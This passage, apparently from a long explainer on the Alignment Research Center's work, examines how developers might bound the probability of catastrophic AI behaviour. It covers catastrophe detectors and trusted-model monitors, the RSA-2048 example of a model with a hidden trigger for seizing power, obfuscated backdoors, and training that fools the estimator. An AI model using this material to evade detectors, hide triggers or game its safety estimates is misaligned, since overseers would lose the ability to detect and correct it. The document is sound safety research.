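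This works only if c is above zero for every kind of catastrophe. If C has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and the model can identify them, the model can take them freely while p stays at zero. False alarms can hide the difference between a deceptive model and a benign one, although they don't make an upper limit on harm unsound. If C wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, a deceptive model that would be caught once in a billion outputs is flagged at almost the same rate as a benign one.

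ARC says it doesn't yet know how to build a suitable detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action a stronger model proposes. The weaker model could take much longer to think, question the stronger one and look for inconsistencies, run its own experiments, and flag anything it doesn't understand. Matolcsi doubts that a trusted model would necessarily stay trustworthy if many copies of it debated for a very long time. ARC has not made the detector a priority because it thinks its search for estimation methods is more likely to fail than its search for a useful definition of catastrophe.

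In case a model can fool C, ARC would add an anomaly detector A, which returns 1 when an output passes C for an unusual reason. Training would then lower the average of max{C, A} instead of the average of C. But A would have to come from mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly set aside.

ARC assumes that C is too slow for the developer to run on every output and block whatever it flags. ARC adds that blocking an action in an emergency could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a comment on ARC's proposal, argues that if C is a single run of a weak model, the developer can check every output, which would solve most of the problems that estimation is meant to address. But if C needs long deliberation by many copies of a model, she has to estimate the behaviour of that whole system, and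 methods for a single network may not extend to it. The commenter suggests that researchers might start on this harder problem now.

### Harm from many actions

The detector labels one output at a time, but an agent may take thousands of actions to complete a task. If each action has at most a 10^−9 chance of triggering C, the chance that at least one of 10,000 actions triggers it is at most 10^−5. This holds even if the actions depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

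The sum covers only harm that C can detect in a single action. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small changes to a company's software, and 20 of them together let outsiders read its customers' data. Each change may look harmless, so C may pass all 1,000. To detect the harm, C has to evaluate the whole sequence. M(x) then becomes the record of a long interaction, and D has to describe how software, websites and people respond to what the agent does. The developer can't specify this distribution by collecting inputs in advance, because a different model would have received different responses.

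Some harms take even longer to appear. One risk Winer lists is that a model might sabotage the training of its successor, which might then attempt a coup. If C covers only the present model's actions, it has to detect the sabotage years before the damage. The researcher who returned to ARC makes no promise about later systems either. An aligned AI that builds another AI may be as uncertain as people are about whether the new one is aligned.

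### From an estimate to a safety case

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the developer uses the number. A rough estimate may be good enough as a training signal, but in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, she has to account for each gap. If at most a share r of real inputs break the transfer rule, and C flags every harmful output with probability at least c, the probability of harm in use is at most

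k·p/c + r.

Suppose p is 10^−9, k is 100, c is 1% and r is one in a million. The limit is then 1.1 in 100,000, or 11,000 times p. Lowering p alone could never bring the limit below one in a million. An analysis of the model's internals is meant to supply only p. The other three quantities depend largely on users, the world and the detector.

For today's leading models, developers can't yet obtain even p this way. In August 2026 Christiano gave the example of testing GPT-5.6 on random mathematics problems from a simple distribution. He can measure how often it solves them, but he can't predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The inputs are fully specified and a correct answer is easy to define, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unknown D or an unreliable C. He describes interpretability in current alignment research as helping to detect and forecast misalignment, which could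 justify further precautions or support regulation.

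## Rare triggers and computation that cannot be read

To illustrate the hardest case for a developer who wants to bound p, Christiano imagines a model that behaves well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, and then tries to seize power. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but nobody is known to have found the right pair. A red team could therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write an input that makes it misbehave. But someone will probably have enough computing power to factor the number one day, and the model may then read the factors in the news.

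### An accurate estimate of almost zero

The developer could try Hilton's remedy for the 2032 model and randomise the detail she can't get right. Her D would then consist of realistic reports that someone has factored RSA-2048, each giving a random prime of the right length as a factor. There are roughly 10^305 such primes and only two are factors of RSA-2048, so p is about 10^−305.

A perfect estimator would return this number. It is correct for D but useless as a warning, because once the factors are public, anyone can paste them into a message.

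Training on the estimate wouldn't help either. If she adds it to the training loss, removing the trigger lowers the total by only 10^−305. Improving the model's ordinary loss by one part in a trillion would lower it about 10^293 times as much. In practice, the trigger would have no effect on training, because the 32-bit numbers commonly used can't represent anything between zero and about 10^−45.

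She could instead minimise the logarithm of the estimate, which keeps falling as p approaches zero. But this helps only if the trigger accounts for most of p. If the model also has a 10^−20 chance of causing a catastrophe in some other way, removing the trigger reduces p by one part in 10^285.

All of this applies even if the trigger is not hidden. The weights might contain a readable check for the factors, and anyone who found it would be alarmed because they would expect the factors to appear eventually. D doesn't include that expectation, so p doesn't reflect it.

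### Describing an input that nobody can write

ARC's ideas for widening D, such as adding noise or using a red team's method of producing inputs, don't solve the problem, because no process the developer can run has a noticeable chance of producing the factors. ARC calls these ideas rough and accepts that they would miss a deceptive model that picked a cryptographic puzzle it expected people to solve.

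Another of Christiano's proposals makes the adversary's job easier. As *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains, the adversary no longer has to produce an input, only a description of one, called a *pseudo-input*. Here the description could be "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The developer then estimates

P(C(M(x)) = 1, given that x fits the description).

For Christiano's model this probability is close to 1, so training has something to reduce. Calculating it without an example of x would require assuming that the model's check succeeds and working out from the weights what follows. ARC expects its estimation methods to do this.

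The difficulty is deciding which descriptions count. A model might misbehave only on a text whose cryptographic hash is all zeros. Cryptographers believe that such texts exist but haven't proved it, and if none do, the model is harmless. An adversary who may suppose anything about a model's internals can also make a good model look bad. For example, a model may need to predict what a hostile system would do, and it would look hostile itself if the adversary supposed that this prediction controlled its actions. So the developer has to weigh each description by how likely it is to come true.

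ARC again mainly hopes that the estimate can use the same information the model uses. If the model checks its input for the factors because it predicts that someone will publish them, the estimate should give that event a substantial probability, even though nobody can write the factors down.

This is hard to reconcile with deduction-projection estimators, which describe activations by a probability distribution. If the distribution includes only activations that real inputs produce, it corresponds to some distribution over inputs, and nobody can construct one that gives the factors a reasonable probability. If it includes impossible combinations of activations, a model that checks its own calculations will appear to fail checks that it always passes, and the estimate could be wildly wrong. ARC suggests that an estimator may have to track only summary quantities such as means and covariances,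 whether or not any real distribution could have them.

The estimator would also have to recognise common causes. Suppose the model runs ten checks that the factors it is given are genuine, and each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing. The presumption of independence gives a probability of 10^−30 that all ten pass. But a real factorisation would pass them all, so the true probability could be as high as one in 1,000.

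ARC has not turned any of these remedies into an algorithm that handles the RSA-2048 case.

### Obfuscated programs

Christiano's model has an input that nobody can find, but its weights may be readable. Cryptographers have shown that a program itself can be made unreadable. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but conceals how it was originally written. Two programs of the same size may give the same output for every input, as when one adds x to itself and the other multiplies x by two. If one of them is obfuscated, no polynomial-time algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing at which one it was. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator based on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

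Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, concludes that if someone obfuscated a model's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. Two networks can behave identically even though one has a simple structure and the other a tangled one. If both are obfuscated, no efficient method for explaining finished networks can reliably give different explanations for the two, because that would reveal which network was which. The explanations can therefore cover only what the networks have in common, which is essentially their behaviour. The developer wanted an explanation of the weights because she can't observe that behaviour on every input.

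Some questions about behaviour are hard even without deliberate obfuscation. Aaronson points out in his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment* that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given network output 1. Both results are about the worst case, so they rule out a method that works on every network but don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse.

The obfuscator's guarantee applies only to programs with identical behaviour, but a model with a trigger behaves differently from a safe one on at least one input. Researchers therefore needed a further argument to show that obfuscation can hide a trigger.

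### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives that argument using a game in which both players know a class F of functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F, which must differ from f on x\* but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
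4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can run it on as many samples from D as her compute allows. The game gives her an input to judge, so she doesn't have to find the trigger. In the RSA-2048 case, this corresponds to checking the model when it receives the factors.

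The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, he could take two functions that disagree on a single input and use either as the original and the other as the backdoored version.

Suppose F contains only functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker can move the cut-off by at most ε, so he can change the output on x\* only if x\* is within ε of the original cut-off. This happens with probability at most 2ε, so he usually has no valid backdoor. Now suppose F contains every possible function on 1,000 equally likely inputs, and ε is one in 1,000. The attacker can change the output on x\* alone, and the defender can only guess because he can't infer the original output from the other 999.

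The *VC dimension* of F measures this difference. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label with 0s and 1s in every possible way, so it is 1 for the cut-offs and 1,000 for the class of all functions. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

1 − (a constant) × (VC dimension) × ε,

or 1/2 if that is higher, and that no defender can do better except by improving the constant. She can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than one over the VC dimension.

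To do so, she trains several new functions, each on a fresh set of random samples of the suspect function's outputs, and takes their majority vote on the input she was given. She flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. Most of the sets are small enough to contain no input on which f and f\* differ, so the functions trained on them learn to behave like f.

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a VC dimension of a billion and an ε of 10^−12, the proof limits the defender's errors to about 1.5%, using around 200 billion samples for each new function. Rare triggers are hard to find by testing, but their rarity helps the defender here. A function that differs from a normal one on so few inputs must be an unusual member of its class, and a freshly trained function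 is unlikely to be unusual in the same way.

ARC doubts that this strategy would work against a deceptive model. Such a model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training, rather than being random. Training new models could also produce the same deception.

### When the defender has limited time

The voting strategy takes exponential time in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in F from random examples, the defender can use it to win efficiently for small enough ε. But if F contains all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscators and another standard cryptographic tool exist. This is true even if the two circuits differ only on the trigger, and even though the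 defender sees the complete circuit and the trigger.

In some classes of functions, a defender can win easily by using a function's internal workings. A *decision tree* checks one bit of its input at a time, choosing a branch after each check, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Suppose the inputs are random bits and the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. An input has a 2^−30 chance of reaching a particular leaf that is 30 checks deep, so its chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep is less than one in a million. The defender flags any input that reaches such a leaf.

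To see why this catches the trigger, suppose ε is 2^−60. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on the bits the two trees check. If each tree checked fewer than 30 bits, they would disagree on at least 2^−58 of all inputs, which is more than the rules allow. So at least one tree must reach a deep leaf, and it is almost certainly the backdoored one, because the attacker chose the original before learning the trigger.

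This defence runs the tree only on the given input and needs no examples of harm. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic*, and they hope that similar defences would work better against deceptive models than relearning does, but they know of few such defences. Looking for a gate with an unusual combination of inputs does not always reveal a trigger in a logical formula, because Thomas Read found a formula in which the trigger causes no unusual combination at any gate. Rewriting the formula first might solve this. Whether efficient defence is possible for circuits with few layers is an open question.

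A developer might prefer to examine the model once, before releasing it, rather than wait for a suspicious input. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argued that for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights would detect. Aaronson reports that Gunn, Christ and Vafa have since found technical problems in that paper, and he thinks the question needs more work. He also points out that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser and others later showed that for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, a defender can efficiently correct a backdoored function's outputs, on average, without detecting the backdoor.

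### Whether training would produce unreadable weights

These impossibility results matter to a developer only if her model's weights could be obfuscated. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the construction in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, and note that reverse-engineering trained networks is still an active area of research.

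That observation is weak evidence for the worst case. It shows that people struggle to read networks with current tools, whereas the theorem covers every efficient method, and its proof uses a circuit that someone designed to be unreadable. Training selects weights that lower the loss, and neither being readable nor being unreadable lowers it in itself, so training doesn't ensure that an efficient method of reading the weights exists.

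ARC's no-coincidence conjecture implies that when a network has an extremely unlikely property, there is normally a short, checkable reason. Aaronson is pessimistic about even the natural case and suspects that by default the reason would be "totally inscrutable", though neither view has been proved.

The premise is much more plausible when the weights come from a supplier the developer doesn't trust. An attacker can deliberately build in something that training would be unlikely to produce by accident, and the developer has no record of how the attacker did it.

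### Recording structure as it forms

ARC proposes analysing the training as well as the finished weights. This might help because, in the proof about circuits, the attacker builds the circuit from a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. A developer who trains her own model has similar information, since she can record the data, the random choices and every change to the weights. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender sees all the attacker's computations.

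Winer describes how the Alignment Research Center would use such a record. Each time the model learned a fact, the monitoring system would add it to the estimator's advice. The fact might be that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, or that a certain pattern on a Go board calls for a certain kind of move. If the model later made a harmful plan that relied on this fact, the estimator would also have it and could anticipate the plan. Winer accepts "very loosely" that this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest.

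The plan assumes that recording is fast enough for the explanation to take at most a constant multiple of the training time, as in train and explain. But a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights, so tracking a relationship for every pair would take hundreds of millions of times as much work as tracking the weights. ARC hopes to track only the relationships that training selected and to treat the others as random. It has not yet worked through a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to turn structure into advice.

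It is also unclear whether the record can be short enough. The explanation is supposed to be about as long as the weights, but the full training history is far longer. Neyman has asked whether a short summary would always be as useful as the full history, and Aaronson has proposed a possible counterexample.

In his example, the history is a very long number x, and the "trained model" is the remainder when b^x is divided by N, where b and N are fixed and N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Anyone who knows x can also quickly calculate the remainder when c^x is divided by N, for other numbers c. A short digest of x would work just as well, namely the remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p is 3 and q is 5, then N is 15 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 8. If x is 10, the digest is 2, and 7^10 and 7^2 both leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. But for a large N,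 nobody knows how to calculate this digest, or any equally useful short one, without factoring N.

If this kind of obstacle occurred in neural networks, a monitoring system would have to keep the whole history or lose some of its ability to explain the model. The example is artificial, though, and a large enough quantum computer could find the factors.

In the RSA-2048 case, a perfect record could show that training created a check for the factors and connected it to a harmful action, which would be reason enough to retrain the model. But even then, the estimate of p would stay near zero unless the record also gave a reason to expect the factors to appear, such as the model's own forecast that someone will publish them.

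### Training a model to lower its own estimate

Suppose the developer has an estimator that works well on ordinary models, then trains a model to lower its estimated harm probability. The estimate can fall because the model becomes safer or because the estimator becomes less accurate, and training rewards both equally. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* describes the same problem for models that learn from another model's feedback, where exploiting that model's mistakes becomes part of the training objective.

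This happens even without any intention to deceive. Suppose the developer has 1,000 models, each with a p of one in 10,000. Her estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction, with errors in the base-10 logarithm of p that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the models are all equally safe, picking the one with the lowest estimate only picks the largest underestimate. That estimate will be around 6 in 100 million, some 1,700 times too low.

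Now suppose the models do differ, with the logarithm of p varying as much as the errors do. Picking the model with the lowest estimate then gives a safer model, with a p of about 5 in 10 million, roughly 200 times lower than average. But its estimate is about 3 in a billion, which is about 200 times too low, so selection has also made the estimate much less trustworthy.

Training searches far more thoroughly than choosing among 1,000 models does, because each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. If the estimator ignores a kind of relationship between activations, training will not select against harm that depends on that relationship.

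Guarantees of average accuracy don't cover this situation. Wu and colleagues' cumulant propagation theorems apply to random weights, which nobody has adjusted to suit the estimator. Train and explain covers every training algorithm, but each may need its own explaining algorithm. If the developer changes the training to lower the estimate, she may need a new explaining algorithm. Training against the new algorithm's estimates changes the training again, so she may then need another.

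When people supply the feedback, they can correct a reward model's mistakes during training, which reduces the problem. A developer could likewise compare her estimates with test results after each round of training. But she can do this only for harms common enough to appear in tests, and she wants the estimator for harms too rare to appear in them.

She would need an estimator G with a guarantee that survives the search. One suitable form is

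p(θ) ≤ a·G(θ, π) + b

for all the weights θ that training could reach, including when training minimises G, with π standing for whatever explanation accompanies those weights. Here a and b are known constants. If a is 100 and b is 10^−9, lowering the estimate to 10^−10 would show that p is at most 1.1 × 10^−8. Overestimates are permitted, but some useful model must have a low estimate, or training will have nothing to find.

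A sound proof satisfies the inequality with a = 1 and b = 0, no matter how strongly training optimizes against it. But the short proofs found so far give bounds too loose to certify a small p. Heuristic estimates can be low enough to be useful, but nobody has shown that any heuristic estimator satisfies such an inequality for trained networks. Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, includes an adversarially robust estimator in the plan, but nobody has built one yet.
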